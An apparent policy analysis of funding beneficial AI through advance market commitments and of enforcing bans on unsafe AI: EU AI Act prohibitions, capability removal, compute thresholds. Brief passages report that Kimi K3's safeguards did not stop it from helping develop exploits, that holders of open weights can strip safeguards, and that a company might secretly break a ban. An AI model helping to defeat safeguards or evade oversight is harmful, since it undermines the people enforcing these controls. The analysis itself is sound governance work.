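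He argues that this would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI, because company law and stock markets already exist. He also argues that many governments might struggle to pay their share of an intergovernmental project. When he wrote in 2025, several of the leading AI developers were still privately held. Anthropic has since become the first major frontier developer to sell shares to the public, which brings the industry closer to his model.

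Bostrom also argues that the model would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and, by his estimate, 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be 0.96. The difference is small, and he acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model.

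Bostrom's model is less useful for steering applications, because it includes no budget for products that lose money. Charities could buy shares and use their votes or dividends, governments could tax the profits, and boards could consider more than profit. Bostrom also suggests that a company might offer some tools free or at cost to avoid public resentment. But a charity can own a large part of an AI company and still spend very little for years, as the OpenAI Foundation did. Most of the tax revenue would go to the United States, which Bostrom gives as one reason other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI.

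### Buying AI for people the market neglects

The Frontier AI Collaborative, proposed by Ho and colleagues, comes closer to a fund for beneficial applications. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, partly modelled on Gavi, which pays for vaccination in low-income countries. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, and use it to buy access to frontier systems or pay their developers to adapt them. It would then distribute the results to people the market serves badly. It might also develop its own systems, but would not have to.

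Ho and colleagues say companies may neglect these people. The companies' systems may not work well in their languages or reflect local values, and may be too expensive. The Collaborative could charge poorer users less and work with local businesses and charities to find out what they need. It could also use advanced AI for protection, for example to fix weaknesses in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

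They see two main difficulties. First, they doubt whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes would, because many communities lack the internet connections, training and local businesses needed to benefit from AI, and providing these would be expensive. Second, the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology, because a system that can protect infrastructure could probably also help somebody attack it. They suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude some states, or admit only those that accept rules on how they use AI.

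A Collaborative that bought access could run on the smaller of the two budgets, but it would depend on companies to keep selling to it at a reasonable price. Long-term contracts would reduce that risk. Gavi buys vaccines in bulk and has used advance market commitments to persuade manufacturers to supply poor countries. A fund for AI could try the same.

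## Could a guaranteed market bring beneficial AI applications into being?

Gavi promised to top up vaccine prices because manufacturers expected to earn little in poor countries. Developers of some AI applications face a similar problem, especially when governments are the only likely buyers.

### Why a developer might never start

Suppose an outbreak-forecasting tool would cost $100 million to develop, with an even chance of success. A working tool would be worth $300 million to health ministries after running costs. The expected benefit is $150 million, so the project is worth doing.

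But by the time the ministries negotiate a price, the developer has already spent its $100 million and can't get it back. If the ministries buy together, they can offer barely more than the running costs, and the developer will still be better off accepting than selling nothing. Even if it bargains well enough to keep half of the $300 million, it can expect only $75 million on average, because the tool may fail. That is less than the $100 million it has to spend, so a developer that foresees this will not start.

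Economists call this the hold-up problem. A consortium can make it worse, because governments that buy together have more power to push prices down. The problem is also worse for software, because serving one more user often costs very little, so a strong buyer can demand a very low price.

### How an advance commitment solves the problem

An advance market commitment (AMC) settles the terms before the developer spends its money. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, analysed the idea mathematically. All three economists had helped to design the first vaccine AMC, which had four main parts:

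- a specification of what the product must do to qualify
- a fund that tops up the price of early sales, so that the developer can recover its costs
- a cap that keeps the price low after the top-ups end
- a supply commitment, under which the seller promises a certain quantity for a certain number of years

The sponsor has to put the fund beyond its reach, for example in an escrow account. If the sponsor could take the money back, it would bargain as hard as before. No such fund backed the American government's 1967 promise to use Intelsat's satellites.

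The supply commitment is there because hold-up also leads manufacturers to build factories that are too small. Suppose a dose of vaccine costs $2 to make, plus $1 for its share of the factory. Ideally, the manufacturer would keep expanding the factory until one more dose was worth only $3 to the buyer. But if it expects to keep half of the gains from each sale, it needs $2 of gains to recover each $1 it spends on the factory. It will therefore stop expanding when one more dose is worth $4, and doses worth between $3 and $4 won't be made.

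A top-up alone does not fix this when there is only one manufacturer. A $1.5 billion fund that adds $3.50 to each dose can subsidise about 430 million doses. A factory that makes 200 million a year would use up the fund in just over two years, and one that makes 50 million would take almost nine. The manufacturer collects the whole fund either way. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the manufacturer loses nothing by waiting, so it has no extra reason to build the larger factory. With a supply commitment, a manufacturer that promises a quarter of the target can collect at most a quarter of the money.

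*Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) simulated a guaranteed market with and without tying the money to supply. With one manufacturer, the tie raised production from 55 million doses a year to 200 million. With three competing manufacturers, production reached 200 million even without the tie. But when the fixed cost of capacity rose from $4 to $10 a dose, manufacturers produced nothing with the tie and 32 million doses without it.

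Factory size matters less for software. Kremer, Levin and Snyder found that even a simple top-up can persuade a company to begin research, because that decision depends on the total the company expects to receive.

The specification matters more, because a product that does not yet exist is hard to describe. In the economists' model, a company can skip the research and make something useless that still meets the written terms. The sponsor may approve it, since the money is locked in the fund and the sponsor can recover some of it by making a deal with the company. The economists therefore recommend that the country using the product pay a small part of the price. They call this payment a "kill switch", because the subsidy stops if the country refuses to pay.

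### How large the promise would have to be

Suppose ministries' later payments for the forecasting tool cover only its running costs. The developer must spend $100 million for a 50% chance of the top-up, so the top-up must exceed $200 million for the developer to expect a profit. If it arrives four years after the spending and investors want a 10% annual return, it must exceed $293 million ($200 million × 1.1⁴).

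Competition raises the figure further. Suppose two developers each have an independent, even chance of success and split the money equally if both succeed. A successful developer is then equally likely to get all of the money or half of it, or 75% on average. The fund must therefore exceed $267 million, before interest.

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Top-up needed | Sponsor's average payment |
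|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 75% | $267 million | $200 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | $343 million | $300 million |

On average, the sponsor pays the developers' combined costs, as it would with grants, but it pays nothing if they all fail. A second developer raises the chance of getting a tool worth $300 million by 25 percentage points, which adds $75 million in expected value but $100 million in costs. Attracting that developer would be worthwhile only if competition also brought a better tool, an earlier one or a lower price.

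A real sponsor would not know these numbers. Developers usually know more about their own costs than the sponsor does, so it risks offering too little to attract anyone or so much that critics call it a giveaway.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In March 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15% of the annual target of 200 million doses, so each company could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. They received $7.00 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 afterwards. The fund's top-up of $3.50 a dose covered about 64 million of each company's 300 million doses.

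The buyers committed to fewer doses than the sellers did. Snyder and colleagues report that UNICEF, which bought the vaccines on Gavi's behalf, guaranteed to buy only 20% of GSK's promised doses in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. GSK would have borne much of the loss if demand had been low.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2020 three companies had developed qualifying vaccines and countries had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccines might have saved some of those lives even without the AMC, since Gavi might have bought them anyway.

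To estimate the AMC's effect, the economists compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in 73 poorer countries by coverage worldwide. The poorer countries caught up with the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If that vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. If the AMC caused the whole difference, its $1.5 billion comes to about $120 per year of healthy life saved, not counting the ordinary price of the doses.

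The AMC probably did not cause the whole difference. The economists acknowledge having no valid comparison for the programme as a whole, but argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption would justify the AMC. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, also found faster adoption than for comparable vaccines, but attributed part of the success to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. Gavi's final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, concluded that demand might have been high even without the AMC.

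The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) calculates that GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund. Production still fell up to 29 million doses short of demand between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF also thought the price was too high because the designers had poor information about manufacturing costs.

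Kremer and colleagues replied to complaints about the price by comparing the risks of overpaying and underpaying. Overpaying would have wasted some money, but underpaying might have led companies to refuse, leaving children without the vaccine. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2.00 if the lower price carried more than a 1.5% risk of refusal. (Their main text gives 4%, but the formula in their appendix supports 1.5%.) They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. Their argument also depends on the vaccine's large and well-measured benefits, and an AI forecasting tool would have no such record when the consortium set its price.

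The case is better evidence about supply than about invention, because the first two vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. GSK had European approval a year before it signed its contract. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, though it did encourage companies to sell existing ones in cheaper multi-dose vials. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019 and had also received substantial direct funding.

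The closest AI equivalent to the vaccine case would be a commitment to adapt existing models for people the market neglects, as the Frontier AI Collaborative would do. The vaccine case is much weaker evidence that a consortium could get companies to invent something new, such as a tool for ethical deliberation.

### Guaranteed purchases of carbon removal

Frontier, a subsidiary of the payments company Stripe, uses an AMC for a less mature technology, permanent carbon removal. Frontier began in 2022, when several companies promised to buy $1 billion of removal by 2030. In June 2026, buyers including Google, Shopify and Anthropic added $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

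Most of the money goes into contracts that pay suppliers an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide after they remove it. These contracts made up $254 million of the $264 million that Frontier's buyers contracted in 2025, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*. Younger companies can get smaller payments in advance. Frontier's *AB 1305 Disclosure* warns that buyers have no recourse if these companies fail to deliver, so the advance payments amount to push funding.

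By October 2026 the buyers had contracted for 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total. That was up from just 1,716 tons as of 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal*.

Many deliveries are not due for years. Gulam (2026) reports in *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* that Frontier's buyers agreed in October 2026 to pay $11.7 million to the Omani-founded company 44.01 for turning 20,932 tonnes of carbon dioxide into underground rock between 2028 and 2031. That is about $559 a tonne, whereas Frontier looks for methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne.

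Some suppliers will probably never deliver. CFO Dive reported contracts worth $698 million in June 2026, $19 million more than in October, so some contracts have presumably lapsed or shrunk. Buyers who pay on delivery keep their money if a supplier fails to deliver, but they don't get the carbon removal.

Frontier reports that the carbon removal field grew from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds in 2026. Frontier can't take credit for all of that growth, since more than 350 other companies also began buying carbon removal in those years. It is more selective than the vaccine AMC, which was open to any manufacturer that met the specification. Frontier's staff choose each supplier and negotiate each price, so they can drop an approach that looks unpromising, but a company that starts work has no guarantee that Frontier will buy from it.

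Frontier's managers now see lasting demand as the main uncertainty. They plan to concentrate the new money on ten to fifteen large bets and want evidence that government policy will support demand after the contracts end. An AI consortium would also need to plan for lasting demand, because an outbreak-forecasting tool is of little use if ministries stop paying for it when the top-ups run out.

### Writing the terms for a forecasting tool

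Suppose the consortium offers developers $6 million for each of the first 40 health ministries that adopt a qualifying outbreak-forecasting tool, or $240 million in all. The tool must give every district a monthly probability of an outbreak. Each ministry pays a small fee, which the consortium's money tops up. For ten years, the developer must serve any of the 40 ministries that asks, at a capped price once the top-ups end. In the earlier example, $240 million would be enough to attract one developer, but not two that expected to share it.

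The hard part is deciding what qualifies. A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for an outbreak and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. If 1% of districts have an outbreak each month, a tool that always forecasts zero gets a nearly perfect score of 0.01 without ever warning anyone.

### Gaming the test

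A developer has an incentive to pass the test as cheaply as possible. If the consortium tested tools on past outbreaks, reports of those outbreaks might already be in a model's training data. The consortium could instead test each tool on future outbreaks, in districts it chose after developers submitted their final versions. It could require a minimum number of early warnings, limit false alarms and compare the results with a simple forecast based on past averages.

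A useless tool could still win by luck. If 100 developers enter useless tools and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring a second, independent test lowers the chance that any tool passes them all to 22%, and a third lowers it to about 1%. But serious outbreaks are rare, so three good tests might take years, and the developer would have to wait until then to be paid.

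Charging ministries a fee adds another check, because officials can refuse to buy a tool that passes the tests but doesn't help them. But a fee that poor countries can afford may be too small to make officials think hard about the purchase.

### General models may get there first

A general-purpose model might meet the specification before anybody finishes a specialised tool. The consortium could then owe $240 million for something ministries could get with an ordinary subscription. Kremer and colleagues similarly note that even a very good malaria vaccine would be useless if genetic modification wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The risk of being overtaken by another technology is probably greater for AI, because general models improve at many tasks at once.

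The consortium could pay only for a tool that beats the best general model on sale on the day of the test, perhaps by 20%, with both using the same data. If no tool met that standard, ministries could use the general model.

This rule would move the risk to the developer, which would have to guess how good other companies' models will be in several years. If its chance of success fell from 50% to 25%, the top-up would have to exceed $400 million instead of $200 million. The companies that build general models would also know more about their own next releases, so a smaller developer might not want to compete with them. A shorter deadline would reduce the uncertainty but exclude harder projects.

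### Copies cost almost nothing

A vaccine manufacturer needs more factory space to make more doses, but a software company can supply the same program to another ministry at almost no cost beyond computing, local data and training. If the company receives $6 million for every ministry that adopts the program, it has a strong incentive to sign up ministries that will never use it.

The consortium could pay most of the money when the tool passes its tests and the rest over several years, based on how much each ministry uses it. But usage is a poor measure of value, since an official can open a forecast every morning and ignore it. Paying more at the start also weakens the ministries' power to stop payment if the tool proves useless.

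Competitors may copy the tool cheaply, for example by training their own systems on its forecasts, and then claim part of the fund. The consortium could reserve 70% of the money for the first developer to qualify. That would protect the developer that took the greatest risk, but leave little to attract developers of a better tool a year later. The vaccine AMC kept some money back for later manufacturers because its sponsors wanted competition. Kremer and colleagues warn that keeping money back weakens the incentive to be first when nobody has invented the product yet.

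### Paying for what companies would build anyway

Large AI companies may do some public work without a subsidy if they expect business later. In 2025 the British government sought a partner to develop an AI assistant for users of public services, starting with a 12-month unpaid pilot, according to techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement*. An advance market commitment (AMC) for a product like that might have paid for something companies were willing to build anyway.

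Suppose the consortium pays $200 million for a working forecasting tool, and there is a 60% chance that somebody would have built it by the same date without the AMC. There is then only a 40% chance that the money paid for a tool that would not otherwise have existed by that date, so each such tool costs the consortium $500 million on average.

Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists "additionality" among its criteria, meaning that a project must remove carbon that nobody would otherwise remove. An AI consortium could similarly pay only for features that the market neglects, such as forecasts for countries with poor health records. It could also hold an auction in which developers bid the smallest top-up they would accept. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their need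 for it. An auction would also work badly with only two or three bidders.

Politics may make this harder. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with nearly finished products have the most reason to lobby for an AMC, and that politicians like quick results. Both pressures favour products that would probably have appeared anyway. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, some for nearly finished products and some for distant ones.

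### Prizes

The top-up arithmetic also applies to a prize. The main difference is that the winner does not have to sell anything. Kremer and colleagues warn that a prize can produce something that meets the rules but not users' needs.

Software costs almost nothing to copy, which makes prizes more attractive for AI than for vaccines. The consortium could require the winner to publish its software, so that every ministry could use it without a licence fee. This would suit a tool that needs little maintenance, such as a program that checks medical records for errors. It would be less suitable for outbreak forecasting, which needs new data and continuing support. Publishing a tool that could help an attacker would also be risky, because the consortium could not withdraw it later.

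### Ordinary purchases with safety conditions

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer chooses a supplier and can adjust the work as the buyer's needs become clearer, which suits applications that are hard to specify years in advance. The buyer can also test products before committing. For example, the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a British platform that can assess up to 100 models at once on military tasks, for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

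A consortium could make similar tests a condition of every contract. It might also require suppliers to report serious failures and let independent experts try to make the system misbehave. An AMC could include the same conditions, but the consortium would have to set them before the developer began work. Adding an expensive safety test after the developer had spent $100 million would recreate the hold-up problem, but if the consortium promised never to add one, it could not respond to dangers discovered later. Short contracts avoid this dilemma because the buyer can update the conditions at each renewal, but they give the developer less security.

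The conditions would influence small suppliers more than large ones. The whole $240 million offer equals about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of October 2026. A company of that size might decline the contract if it had to change its main models to meet the conditions.

### What governments have promised so far

The clearest recent advance market commitment (AMC) for AI is for chips. In November 2025 the British government promised £100 million for AI hardware from British start-ups. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that the government modelled the scheme on its purchases of Covid vaccines and that the chips must meet set performance standards. Lumai, a chip company that hopes to benefit, calls the scheme a set of AMCs in its blog post *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025).

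By June 2026 the commitment had grown to £150 million, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. It is part of a plan for a national supercomputer, which the government expects to deploy in 2030. The specification is probably easier to write than one for outbreak forecasts, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and energy use directly. But the government aims to help British industry, and the chips could run harmful applications as well as beneficial ones.

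Private buyers have made advance purchases too. The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* describes orders for computing capacity that Mistral, a French AI company, has yet to build. One of the buyers, the chip-equipment maker ASML, is also a major investor in Mistral, so its order may be weak evidence of what other customers want.

Britain has used ordinary procurement for AI applications. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* describes a scheme in which government departments become early customers of small AI companies. Ministers launching its first competitions said it might, for example, shorten hospital waiting lists, improve patient care and strengthen national security, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

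The government has since increased the scheme's budget to £180 million, and on 2 December 2026 it announced the first two contracts. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that one company will help the armed forces use AI, including on the front line, and the other will try to make the state's AI computing cheaper. Health projects may follow. But if a consortium let each member's ministries choose what to buy, much of its money for "beneficial" AI could go to defence unless members reserved some for purposes agreed in advance.

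## Could bans on unsafe AI be defined and enforced?

If a consortium refuses to pay for a harmful AI application, other buyers may still want it. To stop them the consortium would need a ban, which could apply to any of three things:

- A use. The consortium could forbid police to predict crimes from people's faces. They could still use the same model to write reports.
- A capability. It could forbid companies to release a model that can design pathogens, whatever the customer wants it for.
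- A training run. It could forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, before anybody knows what the model will be able to do.

Officials can recognise harm most easily in how people use a model, but a popular model has too many users to watch. The few companies that carry out the largest training runs are easier to supervise, but officials can't tell from the amount of computation in a run whether the model will be harmful.

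### The uses that the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the original eight:

- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement
- scoring people on personal data unrelated to the matter at hand
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from biometric data alone
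- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- detecting emotions in workplaces and schools
- manipulating people with deceptive or subliminal techniques
- exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability
- inferring political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data

Most of these bans depend on the circumstances. For example, police may identify faces in real time to prevent a terrorist attack. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is illegal only if it meets every condition of a ban. Most systems that fall under an exception count as high-risk instead, which brings stricter duties.

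None of the eight bans mentions engineered pathogens or automated AI research, the dangers that most worry MacAskill. The Act instead requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

In July 2026 the EU added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. The ban followed an international outcry when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated sexualised images of real people, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

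The new rule, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids a company to sell a system it intends for making such images. It also forbids a company to sell a system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. Users break the rule only if they use a system in order to make such images.

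The regulation explicitly allows developers to build tools that can generate and alter images. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its filters, usage limits and monitoring reliably block the illegal pictures. Regulators judge these measures against the state of the art, so the requirements become stricter as safety techniques improve.

A consortium could copy this wording for other applications. It makes the company responsible for what its customers can easily do, without requiring a list of every forbidden request. But the regulation accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, and what is sufficient depends on the harm. If people make a million forbidden requests and a filter blocks 99.9% of them, 1,000 still succeed. That failure rate might be tolerable for some applications, but not for a system that designs pathogens.

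### Who enforces the EU's bans

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems under the Act when the provider also made the underlying model, or when the system is built into a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. The AI Office also takes complaints from the public and confidential reports from people who work with AI developers.

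Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $80 billion, 7% would be $5.6 billion.

There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission and national authorities started enforcing the original bans only on 2 August 2026, 18 months after they took effect, and the Commission named no case or fine in its announcement. On the first day of the nudification ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

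That same day, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. One day is too short to judge the ban. The shortage of regulators is more worrying, because EU countries were supposed to appoint them by August 2025. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes concerns that relying mainly on national authorities could make enforcement uneven.

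The companies that are easiest to regulate may least need the EU's ban on AI nudifiers. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said most AI providers already try to prevent sexual deepfakes and would face minimal costs, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. A website that exists to make them has no reason to prevent them, and its operator may be outside the EU. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker still expects the ban to make such content harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards, as Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports.

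Governments may want to use the banned applications themselves. Hungary passed a law that allows facial recognition at Pride events, although legal experts say the AI Act prohibits this, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. A new AI consortium would probably find it even harder to make a member comply, because it would lack the EU's courts and decades of experience in enforcing common rules.

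### Removing a capability

A ban on a capability is practical only if developers can leave that capability out of their models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported an attempt to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks that had become mixed into the training data and practice tasks, but kept general coding skills, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

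Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model could still do most of the tasks and outperformed the previous model.

A likely reason is that hacking relies on skills that ordinary programmers also need. A model that can analyse how a program works can often find ways to break it. Removing more of the hacking capability might also have removed some of the coding ability that customers pay for. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless.

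This is one company's attempt with one method, and other capabilities may be easier to remove. Designing a pathogen, for example, probably depends more on specialised knowledge that few other customers need. Automated AI research looks more like hacking, because it draws on programming, mathematics and the ability to plan experiments. It may therefore be among the hardest capabilities to remove from a useful model, and it is the one MacAskill most wants to restrict.

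### Banning all large training runs, or only some

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one highly secure international institution a monopoly on all advanced AI development. Its member countries would ban every other training run above a threshold, which the paper suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. They would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Smaller, specialised models would remain legal.

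MacAskill's rule is narrower, because it bans only large runs that aim at dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research. The threshold in his draft treaty, 10²⁷ FLOP, is also a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The two rules would treat the same training runs outside the project very differently:

| Size and purpose of the run | MAGIC | MacAskill's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, cancer screening | Allowed | Allowed |
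| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, cancer screening | Banned | Allowed, probably under oversight |
| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, automating AI research | Banned | Banned |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, automating AI research | Banned | Allowed |

MacAskill's rule would allow a large medical model that MAGIC would forbid. But it would also allow a project openly devoted to automating AI research if it used half the threshold amount of computation.

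MacAskill's note for Forethought describes two ways to apply the rule. In the permission version, a company needs the project's approval before any run above the threshold. The project approves companies that it trusts, that accept oversight, and that agree not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the prohibition version, nobody needs approval, but it is illegal to make a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves this automation. MacAskill considers the permission version more restrictive but less risky, and his draft treaty uses it.

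The two versions also test different things. The permission version depends partly on what a company intends, so it could miss a coding assistant that was trained for banks but turned out to be good at automating AI research. The prohibition version depends on what the model can do, so it would catch this assistant, but only once it existed. It could also punish a company for a skill that nobody had foreseen. A treaty could combine the two by requiring approval before a training run and testing the model during and after it.

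### How many models are above the threshold

No public count of models above 10²⁷ FLOP seems to exist, and many companies don't disclose how much computation they use. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) allows a rough estimate. It covers publicly known models notable for their performance, cost, use or influence.

Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Computation in the largest runs was growing by a factor of about 4.6 a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached 10²⁷ by around August 2026. Epoch AI also projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80. Most of them would be well below 10²⁷, so probably only a handful are above MacAskill's threshold so far.

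That number will grow. If the count for 10²⁷ follows the count for 10²⁶ with a lag of about 18 months, it will reach roughly 30 by mid-2028. The number of companies would be smaller, because one company can train several models. The project could raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable.

Progress in training methods is a reason to lower the threshold instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability level falls by two-thirds each year. The following table assumes that this rate continues, that a training run lasts 100 days, and that each of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum. Costs are based on MIRI's 2025 price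 of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

| Year | Computation to match a 10²⁷ run from 2026 | H100 chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 230,000 | $7.2 billion |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 | $800 million |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million |

Few organisations can spend $7 billion on chips, but many could spend $90 million. Newer chips would probably reduce the cost further. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more and more dangerous models, but a threshold lowered to catch them would soon cover hundreds of developers.

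Sudden advances would be harder to plan for. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the design of Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computation. If so, a developer could match an older 10²⁷ FLOP run with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay below MacAskill's threshold.

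### Is an imprecise rule enforceable, like the law on fraud?

MacAskill accepts that nobody can specify exactly which capabilities his rule forbids. He compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which courts enforce even though it cannot list every form of fraud in advance. He thinks the rule would work because it would apply to few companies, inspectors could watch them closely, and penalties could be severe.

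For now, his view is more plausible because there are only a handful of companies to supervise. The project could test each model at regular intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside each company, as he suggests. The EU has already moved in this direction. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

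Fines alone would probably not be enough. Suppose a company expects to gain $1 trillion by secretly becoming the first to automate AI research, and has a 90% chance of getting caught before it gains anything. Its expected gain is $100 billion, so a fine would have to exceed $111 billion to outweigh it (0.9 × $111 billion ≈ $100 billion). That is about twenty times the largest EU fine for a company with $80 billion in revenue. MacAskill's suggested penalties, a ban on training further models and even prison, are more likely to deter executives because a company cannot treat them as a business expense.

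He also argues that companies would have little reason to cheat because they could still earn large profits from other AI. But a company that broke the ban by automating its research could improve its medical, legal and coding products faster than its competitors, which would help it win those permitted markets.

The comparison with fraud has two other weaknesses. Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, whereas a developer can create a dangerous capability by accident. Fraud also remains common, and society tolerates this because one fraud rarely threatens everyone. Bostrom's argument about imperfect bans applies here. If a single violation of an AI ban could start the very fast progress that MacAskill fears, punishing the company afterwards would help little.

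Even if everyone obeyed a vague rule, it would deter some permitted work, because cautious companies would avoid anything close to what it bans, including automated safety research. The project could reduce this problem by publishing examples of permitted work and answering companies' questions before they start training, much as tax authorities do. It would also need a way to correct its advice quickly when a new model proved more capable than expected.

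### Retraining and open weights

The project might approve a model that outsiders later retrain for a forbidden purpose. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model for policy analysis, and somebody else uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to teach it to do AI research. The additional training is 1% of the original and a fiftieth of the threshold, so the treaty would not apply if it counted only new training. The treaty could instead count all the computation used to train a model, including earlier training. The retrained version would then total 2.02 × 10²⁷ FLOP and need a new approval.

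That change would help only while the project knew who had the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers, refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it has much less control over their use. The project would then have to watch everyone with enough hardware to retrain the model, instead of a few large companies.

Safeguards would not solve this, because people who have a model's weights can alter or remove its safeguards. The safeguards may also be weak from the start. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes also found it much less capable at such attacks than the leading American models, so the immediate danger was smaller.

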